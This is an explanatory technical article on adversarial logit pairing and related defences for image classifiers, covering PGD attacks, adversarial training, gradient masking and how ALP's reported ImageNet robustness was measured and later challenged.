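# Adversarial logit pairing and its re-evaluation under stronger attacks

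## How robustness to adversarial examples is trained for and measured

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is a method of training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their training loss penalises a model for giving an image and its altered copy different raw scores (logits). They reported that a model trained this way still classified 27.9% of images correctly under attack on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Such percentages depend on the attack as much as on the model, and within months Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye used a stronger attack to reduce the accuracy of one of the team's released ImageNet models to 0.6%.

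### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and airplane ends in three numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the probabilities are 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for airplane. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. The true class here is cat, so the loss is −ln 0.705, or about 0.35. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the training images.

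The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Scaling the logits does change the probabilities. Halving all three keeps cat in front but lowers its probability to 55%, while multiplying the original logits by ten raises it above 99.99%. A model can therefore become far more or less confident without changing any of its answers. This matters for ALP and two related methods that take less compute, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, because all three methods act directly on the logits.

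Suppose an attacker alters the photograph so that the logits become 1.2, 1.9 and −1.0. The probability of cat falls to 32%, the loss rises to 1.14, and the model answers "dog". With three classes, any loss above ln 3 (about 1.10) guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has less than a third of the probability and another class must have more. With ten classes the threshold is −ln 0.1 (about 2.30), which *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) marks in its plots of the losses its attacks reached. A model can also be wrong at a lower loss. If it puts 49% on cat and 51% on dog, its loss is only 0.71. Some attacks therefore use the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative exactly when the model is wrong. In the photograph example, the attack lowers the margin from 1.0 to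 −0.7.

### What the attacker may do

Researchers usually fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change, as a fraction of the pixel range. At a budget of 16/255, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 84 to 116. Kannan and colleagues describe this limit as a simplification that suits benchmarks, and they expect real attackers of vision systems to use other kinds of change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above half the range lets an attacker turn every picture uniformly grey, so an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 could not have reflected real robustness.

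Perturbation budgets vary by dataset. The usual budget for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is 76.5/255, or 0.3. Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Kannan and colleagues used 12/255 on SVHN, which consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and 16/255 on ImageNet, whose usual benchmark has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images. Robustness on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding MNIST pixels to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, and no such shortcut exists for ImageNet.

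An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only turn a German shepherd into a Doberman, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks there in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Kannan and colleagues followed them. But Athalye and colleagues added that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, but not vice versa.

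Measured robustness also depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and, in the strict version that Kannan and colleagues adopted, cannot query the model. Such an attacker can still build adversarial examples on a different model, and these often transfer to the target.

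### Projected gradient descent

The simplest white-box attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

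Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the true label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. S is the set of perturbations within the budget. Each step moves every pixel up or down by α, and the projection Π then clips any change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. A targeted attack computes the loss on the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

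Four settings determine how strong the attack is. The number of steps and the step size together limit how far a pixel's value can move. With a budget of 16/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel needs eight steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget and sixteen to cross from one edge to the other, so a run of ten steps leaves little room to correct a pixel that first moved in the wrong direction. A random start begins the attack at a random point within the budget, because the gradient at the original image can be misleading. A restart is a fresh run from a new random point. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly after every run, so restarts can lower the reported accuracy but not raise it.

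Mądry and colleagues measured how much these settings mattered for networks they had trained against PGD, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 98.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
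| CIFAR-10 | none | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Strengthening the PGD attack from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy under attack by about four points. The team also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence covers networks trained in the ordinary way or against PGD. A different training loss could produce a loss surface (the loss as a function of the input around one image) so uneven that most PGD runs stall, and a modest run would then be a poor guide to the network's robustness.

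### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples that the trainer generates afresh at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss on image x. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution D. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum for the outer step. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but their training loss did fall steadily.

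Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, since every attack step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. It also lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test images. Their CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The method works only if the attack used during training is strong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on ImageNet with one-step attacks. At a budget of 16/255, the model's accuracy was 73.9% against the one-step attack used in training and 1.5% against an iterative one. They also tried training on iterative examples, but saw no benefit.

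### Upper bounds, lower bounds and gradient masking

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Computing it would require solving the inner maximisation exactly, which for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image means searching over about 268,000 numbers on a loss surface with many local peaks.

An attack that fools a model on an image shows that the model is not robust there, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained Inception v3 that had a clean accuracy of 78.3%, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. Steps that raised the loss on the true class reduced accuracy to 25.9%, while the same number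 of equally sized steps towards the class the model had rated least likely reduced it to 0.7%. The first figure therefore overstates the model's robust accuracy by at least 25 points.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. Low measured loss can come from real robustness or from high obscurity, and the measurement alone is not enough to tell which.

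A proof bounds the figure from the other side. Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), compute a region that contains every set of final-layer outputs an attacker could reach within the budget. If the true class wins everywhere in that region, no adversarial example exists for that image. The region is larger than the set of outputs an attacker can really reach, so the method sometimes fails to certify an image that is in fact safe, and the share it certifies is a lower bound:

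$$\text{proved accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Occasionally the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs coincide. Tjeng and colleagues, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), found adversarial examples for 4.38% of samples on one MNIST classifier at a budget of 0.1 and proved that the rest had none, so its robust accuracy at that budget is exactly 95.62%. For ImageNet, researchers had only upper bounds. Mosbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that proof methods did not work at that scale, and that on smaller data the lower bounds were usually too low to be useful unless training had raised them.

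Gradient masking can make an upper bound on robust accuracy loose without anyone noticing. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explained the flaw with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Suppose a classifier that outputs probabilities is changed to output only the name of its top class. A tiny change to a picture of an airplane then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the classifier still mistakes the same pictures for cats as before. An attacker can train a smooth substitute model, build adversarial examples on it, and transfer them to the original classifier.

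Masking can also arise unintentionally. Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 model from the one-step training described above and found that the training objective has two solutions. The model can become robust, or its loss surface can become so curved near each image that a single gradient step finds only weak perturbations. Their measurements suggested the second. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on a standard model but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained model's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10) but were poor indicators of where the loss was high. Its error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples computed from its own gradients and 36.3% on those transferred from an undefended Inception v4. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so a higher error rate under the black-box attack means the white-box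 attack is missing adversarial examples.

### Defences in early 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the original papers had set.

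Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which left no usable derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, roughly 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the network forwards and used a smooth approximation of it only to compute gradients. This reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients over random draws reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

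The team could not push two of the nine defenses below the robustness their papers claimed. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other, cascade adversarial training, included a term that pulled the logits of clean and adversarial images together, much as ALP later would. Its paper claimed only about 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry's method kept over 70%.

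One successful attack is enough to break a defence, but showing that it is robust means showing that no attack can succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Goodfellow and Kurakin, still judged in their guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers quickly refute most proposed defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-attacked more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than reported for all but one.

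Mądry's method had stood up to scrutiny, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues noted earlier difficulties in applying it there, and every defence tried on ImageNet still left about 99% of images misclassified under strong multi-step white-box attacks. Kannan and colleagues set out to train with PGD on ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days, and then to improve the result by adding a penalty on the logits.

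## Three losses on logits: adversarial pairing, clean pairing and squeezing

Kannan and colleagues modified the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues by training on clean images as well as adversarial ones and penalizing the difference between the logits of each clean image and its adversarial version. While testing why the penalty helped, they arrived at two methods, clean logit pairing (CLP) and logit squeezing, that require less computation because they need no attack during training.

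### Mixed-minibatch PGD

Mądry's method updates the weights on adversarial images only. Kannan and colleagues found that a mixture of clean and adversarial images worked better, as earlier papers by Goodfellow and Kurakin had recommended. They called this mixed-minibatch PGD (M-PGD):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The first term is Mądry's worst-case loss. The second is the ordinary training loss, which helps to keep clean accuracy high. One training step goes as follows:

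1. Draw a minibatch of m clean images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights, from a random start, to get m adversarial copies.
3. Compute the logits of all 2m images and the cross-entropy loss of each against its true label.
4. Update the weights to lower the total.

On ImageNet, the team ran targeted attacks in the second step. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, objected that this is no longer the worst-case problem that Mądry's method is meant to solve, because the attack no longer maximises the loss on the true class. They added that the earlier advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet applied only to evaluation, not to training.

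### Adversarial logit pairing

ALP keeps the steps above and adds one term. Write J for the whole adversarial training loss on a minibatch, f(x) for the logits of image x, and x̃ for its adversarial copy. The model then minimises

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\lVert f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues described their distance only as an L² loss and thought other distances might also work. The squared form here is the one in *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020). *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) puts a factor of one half in front, so the same λ can give penalties of different strengths in different papers.

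For example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and airplane might give a photograph of a cat the logits (4, 1, 0). After the attack, the logits are (1, 3, 0), and the model predicts "dog". The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 3² + (−2)² + 0² = 13. The cross-entropy loss is 0.07 on the clean image and 2.17 on the altered one. Lowering the penalty moves the two sets of logits towards each other, so the cat logit rises from 1 on the altered image and falls from 4 on the clean one. This fall makes the model less confident on clean images, and later research found that it accounts for much of ALP's effect.

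With λ = 1, the penalty in this example is much larger than the classification losses. Such wide gaps are unusual in a trained model. Summers and Dinneen say the adversarial training loss is typically about ten times the pairing loss.

Kannan and colleagues used a weight of 1 on MNIST, where weights from roughly 0.2 to 1 worked about equally well. On SVHN they used 0.5. Most values from 0.5 to 1 helped, while values above 2 did no better than adversarial training alone. They did not state the weight for their ImageNet result. Mosbach and colleagues list a weight of 0.5 for the Tiny ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues later released.

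The argument for ALP is that adversarial training leaves out some information. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the model answers "dog", adversarial training teaches the model that the altered picture still shows a cat, but not that it is closer to the original than to any other picture of a cat. ALP supplies this information. Kannan and colleagues expected it to push the model towards logits that depend on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears, and away from directions in pixel space that matter only to an attacker. They also compared ALP to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. In ALP, the same model learns from its own outputs on clean images when it classifies adversarial ones, and vice versa.

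They offered this explanation as a hypothesis. The penalty only requires the two sets of logits to be close. A model that gave every image the logits (0, 0, 0) would satisfy it perfectly, and only the classification loss rules that out. The penalty doesn't determine whether the model reaches similar logits by attending to the cat's ears or in some less useful way, and their next experiment gave some reason to doubt that it attends to the ears.

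### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

That experiment was an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see how much the rest contributes. Kannan and colleagues kept the pairing penalty but removed the adversarial examples. CLP splits a minibatch of clean images into two halves, pairs the first image of one half with the first image of the other, and so on:

$$J^{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left\lVert f(x^{(i)}) - f(x^{(i+m/2)}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

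Here J^clean is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The pairs are random, so with ten equally common classes about nine pairs in ten show different things. The penalty pushes the logits for a cat and an airplane closer together, which conflicts with the classification loss. The team included CLP only as a point of comparison and was surprised by its high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN.

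The reason they gave for ALP can't explain this result, because two random photographs aren't versions of the same image. Their second hypothesis was that CLP penalises overconfidence by teaching the model to produce smaller logits. For example, suppose a cat has the logits (4, 1, 0) and an airplane (0, 1, 4). Each image has a cross-entropy loss of 0.07, and the pairing penalty is 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. If the model halves all its logits, it still classifies both images correctly, but its probability on the right class drops from 94% to 74% and the cross-entropy loss rises to 0.31. The penalty falls from 32 to 8. At a weight of 0.5, the total loss falls from about 16.1 to 4.3, so training favours the less confident model.

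Logit squeezing applies this idea directly. It drops the pairs and penalises the size of each image's logits. Kannan and colleagues described it in words, as a penalty on the norm of the logits. With the squared norm, which is the usual form of L² regularisation, the loss is

$$J^{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\lVert f(x^{(i)}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

For the cat above, the penalty is 16 + 1 + 0 = 17, and halving the logits cuts it to 4.25. CLP is closely related to squeezing, but it pulls every image's logits towards their average instead of towards zero. This is because the expected squared difference between the logits of two independently drawn images is twice the variance of the logits across the training set. On MNIST, squeezing scored slightly higher under attack than CLP.

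Both methods also relied on noise. The team's best CLP results came from models trained on images with added Gaussian noise, a long-established way of regularising neural networks, and on MNIST they added noise before applying either CLP or squeezing. They added it only during training, unlike defences that randomise the input at test time, several of which Athalye and colleagues had already broken.

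The paper did not state the noise level, and the team released no CLP or squeezing models. Mosbach and colleagues therefore had to choose their own settings when they trained the models again:

| Data | ALP weight | CLP weight | Squeezing weight | Noise for CLP and squeezing (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

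In the team's code for MNIST and CIFAR-10, uds-lsv's *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the data loader adds random noise to every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 and clips the result to that range. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on MNIST, which is larger than the attacker's budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.06, or about 15/255, close to the budget of 16/255 that Mosbach and colleagues used. The training noise is therefore at least comparable in size to the perturbations that the model later faces, although random noise rarely harms the model as much as an attack of the same size.

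### What the methods cost

Kannan and colleagues estimated that if ordinary training takes time N, adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly kN. Summers and Dinneen noted more precisely that each update needs k forward and backward passes for the attack and one more for the weights, with k typically between 5 and 20. A model that ordinarily trains in a day would take about eleven days with a ten-step attack.

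ALP adds little computation to M-PGD, which already computes the logits of both the clean and the adversarial image. The penalty only has to compare them. But ALP still requires the attack, because it needs adversarial copies to pair with the clean images.

CLP and squeezing do not run an attack during training. Their extra computation grows with the number of classes and images but not with network depth, image size or the number of attack steps, so it is negligible beside ordinary training. Kannan and colleagues hoped that CLP would lead to defences that are "essentially free", and argued that developers are more likely to adopt defences that need few resources. The low computation made both methods attractive even where they scored somewhat below adversarial training.

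### Earlier methods with similar penalties

Of the methods Kannan and colleagues discussed, the most similar to ALP is virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed to lower ordinary test error when only a few training images have labels. It perturbs an unlabelled image to change the model's output probabilities as much as possible, then trains the model to give the same probabilities for the original and perturbed images. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. ALP also trains the model to give matching outputs for the two images, but it compares logits instead of probabilities and generates its adversarial examples by attacking the classification loss.

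The pairing penalty can be positive even when the KL divergence is zero. If the attack had changed the cat's logits from (4, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 1), every logit would have risen by 1, leaving the probabilities unchanged and the KL divergence at zero. The pairing penalty would be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, even though the shift affects neither the model's answer nor its confidence. For the harmful change to (1, 3, 0), the KL divergence is 1.82 when measured from the clean probabilities and 2.24 when measured from the adversarial ones, while the squared difference is 13 in either direction.

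In Kannan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, virtual adversarial training improved on Mądry's method, but ALP consistently did better across several settings. ALP also beat a version with the KL divergence reversed. They suggested two possible reasons. The gradients of the KL divergence can become very small, which slows learning, and the pairing penalty responds to shifts in the logits that leave the output probabilities unchanged, which might affect how the model learns. They did not test either explanation separately.

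Label smoothing resembles squeezing more than pairing. In ordinary training, the target probability for the true class is 1, which a model can approach only by making that class's logit ever larger relative to the others. Label smoothing lowers the target to, say, 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other classes. With three classes, the ideal gap between the true class's logit and each of the others is then ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. Label smoothing limits only these gaps, so logits of (102.9, 100, 100) satisfy it as well as (2.9, 0, 0), whereas squeezing would penalise the first set heavily.

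Researchers can also combine a pairing loss with label smoothing. According to the README of *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the Tiny ImageNet code from Mosbach's team builds on the code that Kannan's team released in July 2018. Its default settings include label smoothing of 0.1, so a model trained with a pairing loss and those defaults uses both.

Mixup trains a model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% airplane gets the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. This discourages abrupt changes in the model's output between training images. Earlier studies had reported that label smoothing and mixup each gave some robustness, and Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with both on ImageNet.

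They did not mention the conditional variance penalty, whose formula is closest to ALP's. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, wanted classifiers that keep working when irrelevant features of the images change. One of their examples is a network that detects whether a person wears glasses. In its training images, the people with glasses appear in lower-quality photographs. The network had an error rate below 2% on similar images and above 65% on images where the link between glasses and quality was reversed. Their remedy groups images that share a class and an identity, such as several photographs of the same person wearing glasses, and penalises the variance of the predictions within each group:

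$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j} \left(f(x_i) - \hat{\mu}_j\right)^2$$

G is the number of groups, S_j is the set of images in group j, and μ̂_j is the average prediction in that group. In classification, they applied the penalty to the logits. They also used it on artificially altered images, with the original image as the identity. If a group consists of one clean image and its adversarial copy, this penalty is exactly a quarter of ALP's. In the worked example, the two sets of logits average (2.5, 2, 0) and the variance is 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 3.25, a quarter of ALP's 13.

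Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved that, in a simplified model where the irrelevant features have a linear effect, their penalty, if strong enough, protects against arbitrarily large shifts in those features as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the images in the training groups vary in every direction in which the irrelevant features can later move. Adversarial training does not guarantee such variation, because it generates one altered copy of an image at a time and an attacker can later choose from a vast number of other directions. Mosbach and colleagues, who pointed out the similarity to ALP, noted that the earlier paper did not study perturbations with a fixed budget per pixel.

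Cascade adversarial training had also included a similar term, so penalising differences between logits was not new in 2018. Kannan and colleagues' contribution was to combine the penalty with multi-step adversarial training at ImageNet scale, and to find that versions without any adversarial examples also seemed to work.

### Two recipes called ALP

Researchers have used the name ALP for two different training losses. The general form that Summers and Dinneen wrote down makes the difference easy to see:

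$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda \left\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

With α = 0.5, the model learns to classify both clean and adversarial images, with the pairing penalty added. Kannan and colleagues proposed this loss, up to a constant factor. With α = 1, the middle term disappears, so the model learns to classify only clean images, and adversarial images affect training only through the pairing penalty. Engstrom and colleagues wrote ALP in this second form and criticised it as a fundamental change from Mądry's objective, which trains on adversarial images alone. Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions as "50% AT + ALP" and "Plain + ALP", where AT stands for adversarial training. They also tested α = 0 ("100% AT + ALP"), which adds the penalty to Mądry's original method.

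The two recipes take about the same amount of computation, since both need an attack at every training step, but they penalize wrong answers on adversarial images differently. In the earlier example, the cat has clean logits (4, 1, 0) and adversarial logits (1, 3, 0). If the model shrinks all of them to a tenth, the pairing penalty drops from 13 to 0.13, but the model still classifies the altered picture as a dog. If the loss includes classification of adversarial images, this mistake adds 1.14 in cross-entropy, and training continues to push against it. If the loss covers classification of clean images only, the altered picture adds just the pairing penalty, which is 0.065 at a weight of 0.5. The clean-only recipe can therefore make its pairing penalty small without correcting the wrong answer.

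According to Mosbach and colleagues, Kannan's team mainly advocated the recipe with mixed minibatches, but the ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues attacked was trained to classify only clean examples. The released Tiny ImageNet model was also clean-only, fine-tuned from a model trained on the full ImageNet. An attack that breaks either model is direct evidence against clean-only ALP, but judging ALP combined with adversarial training requires testing models trained that way.

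## The original results, measured with short attacks

Kannan and colleagues tested ALP on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, and the two cheaper variants on MNIST and SVHN only. They attacked every model with PGD. The main white-box results were:

| Data | Perturbation budget | M-PGD | ALP | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |
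| ImageNet (targeted attack) | 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% | none reported |

ALP came out ahead of adversarial training on all three datasets, by about three points on the digits and by 24 on ImageNet.

### MNIST and SVHN

On MNIST the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 from one random start, the same settings as Mądry and colleagues used. The M-PGD baseline also matches their published results exactly, with 93.2% accuracy under white-box attack, 96.0% under black-box attack and 98.8% on clean images. Kannan and colleagues probably copied these figures. If so, the MNIST baseline is a network trained only on adversarial images, not on mixed minibatches.

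ALP reduced the error rate under white-box attack from 6.8% to 3.6%. This gain of 3.2 points is slightly smaller than the 3.9 points of accuracy that Mądry's network lost when its developers attacked it with more steps and restarts. Comparing the two networks is still fair if a stronger attack would hurt both about equally, but a 40-step run can't show whether it would.

Logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under white-box attack, 96.8% under black-box attack and 99.0% on clean images. Kannan and colleagues called this competitive with adversarial training, given how much less computation it needs. Of the 10,000 test images, squeezing classified 80 more correctly than the baseline under black-box attack and 20 more without an attack, but it made twice as many errors as the baseline under white-box attack.

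In the same experiments, training on images with added Gaussian noise, without pairing or squeezing, raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might also produce robustness. Gradient masking would explain the result equally well, since noise in training can change the loss surface near each image without removing the adversarial examples there. The paper reports no test that would distinguish the two explanations.

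The attacks on SVHN used ten steps of size 3/255. Under white-box attack, M-PGD's accuracy fell from 96.9% on clean images to 44.4%. ALP's accuracy was 2.5 points higher than M-PGD's, and CLP's was 5.3 points lower. Under black-box attack, CLP was about level with M-PGD, at 55.8% against 55.4%. CLP's accuracy on clean images was 95.5%.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments used the most computing power. Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 53 workers with Nvidia P100 GPUs, and each run took about six days. They chose Inception v3 because earlier teams had used it, and they had enough computing power to try one other architecture, ResNet-101.

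With ALP, Inception v3 classified 27.9% of the validation images correctly under the targeted white-box attack. The true class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes for 55.4% of images (top-5 accuracy). ResNet-101 did slightly better, with 30.2% and 55.8%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with about 78% for an ordinarily trained Inception v3. Even on these figures, the attack made the model misclassify at least 61% of the images it had classified correctly.

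The abstract reports an improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%, which the authors describe as a twentyfold gain. Kurakin and colleagues had published the 1.5% figure in 2016 for an Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks. They had measured it with 20 steps of 1/255 towards the class that the model rated least likely, while the attack on ALP took at most ten steps of 2/255. The two figures therefore come from models that were trained differently and faced different attacks.

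M-PGD is the better comparison because, as the paper describes them, its loss and ALP's differ only in the pairing penalty. ALP's accuracy is about seven times M-PGD's 3.9%. The choice of baseline matters much less in percentage points, since ALP gains 24.0 points over M-PGD and 26.4 over the older model. Engstrom and colleagues listed the older model's 1.5% as the accuracy of Mądry's method, an easy mistake to make from the abstract, but M-PGD is the closest model to that method in the experiments.

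Kannan and colleagues also said they had answered the open question of whether adversarial training scales to ImageNet, but their adversarially trained model scored 3.9%, only about three points above the 0.7% that Kurakin's team had measured for an undefended Inception v3. Going by these numbers, PGD training barely worked at that scale without the pairing penalty. Later teams got much better results from adversarial training on ImageNet without pairing, so 3.9% was a weak baseline.

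Kannan and colleagues also compared ALP with label smoothing and mixup, using ResNet-101 and white-box PGD:

| Method | Top-1 accuracy under attack | Top-5 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ALP | 30.2% | 55.8% |
| Label smoothing | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Mixup | 0.1% | 1.5% |

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" concluded that ALP is a much stronger defence than mixup or label smoothing. But ALP trains on adversarial examples and the other two methods don't, so the table can't separate the effect of pairing logits from the effect of adversarial training. A ResNet-101 trained with M-PGD would have separated them, but the comparison doesn't include one.

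### Attacks without access to the weights

The best earlier black-box defence on ImageNet was ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues developed it after finding that models trained on their own one-step attacks learn to make those attacks weak. They took some of the training attacks from other, already trained networks. The model being trained cannot influence those networks' gradients, so it can't lower its loss by weakening these attacks. To test the defence, they transferred 20 attacks from three networks that had played no part in training. On 10,000 ImageNet images, their best Inception v3 had 66.6% accuracy under the most harmful of these attacks.

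Ensemble training protected only against attackers who did not have the model's weights. Under white-box iterative attacks, the ensemble-trained models did about as badly as the earlier one-step models. The method was popular as a black-box defence, and Kannan and colleagues noted that all ten top defence teams in a 2017 NIPS competition had used it.

Kannan and colleagues generated adversarial examples on an ALP-trained model and transferred them to the ensemble-trained model, whose accuracy dropped from 66.6% to 47.1%. They also reported 47.1% black-box accuracy for ALP, up from 36.5% for M-PGD, and concluded that ALP and ensemble training tied as the best black-box defence. Elsewhere they gave 46.7% for ALP on the same architecture, which doesn't affect the tie. ResNet-101, the better of the two architectures under white-box attack, reached only 36.0% under black-box attack.

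The transfer attack is the most reliable result in the paper, because it doesn't depend on whether ALP makes a model robust. The ensemble-trained model misclassified those images, so its true robust accuracy cannot be above 47.1%. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) had already reported a 20-step transfer attack in which more than 40% of the adversarial examples fooled the same kind of model. That attack used the combined logits of six other networks, accumulated gradients from one step to the next, and had the same budget of 16.

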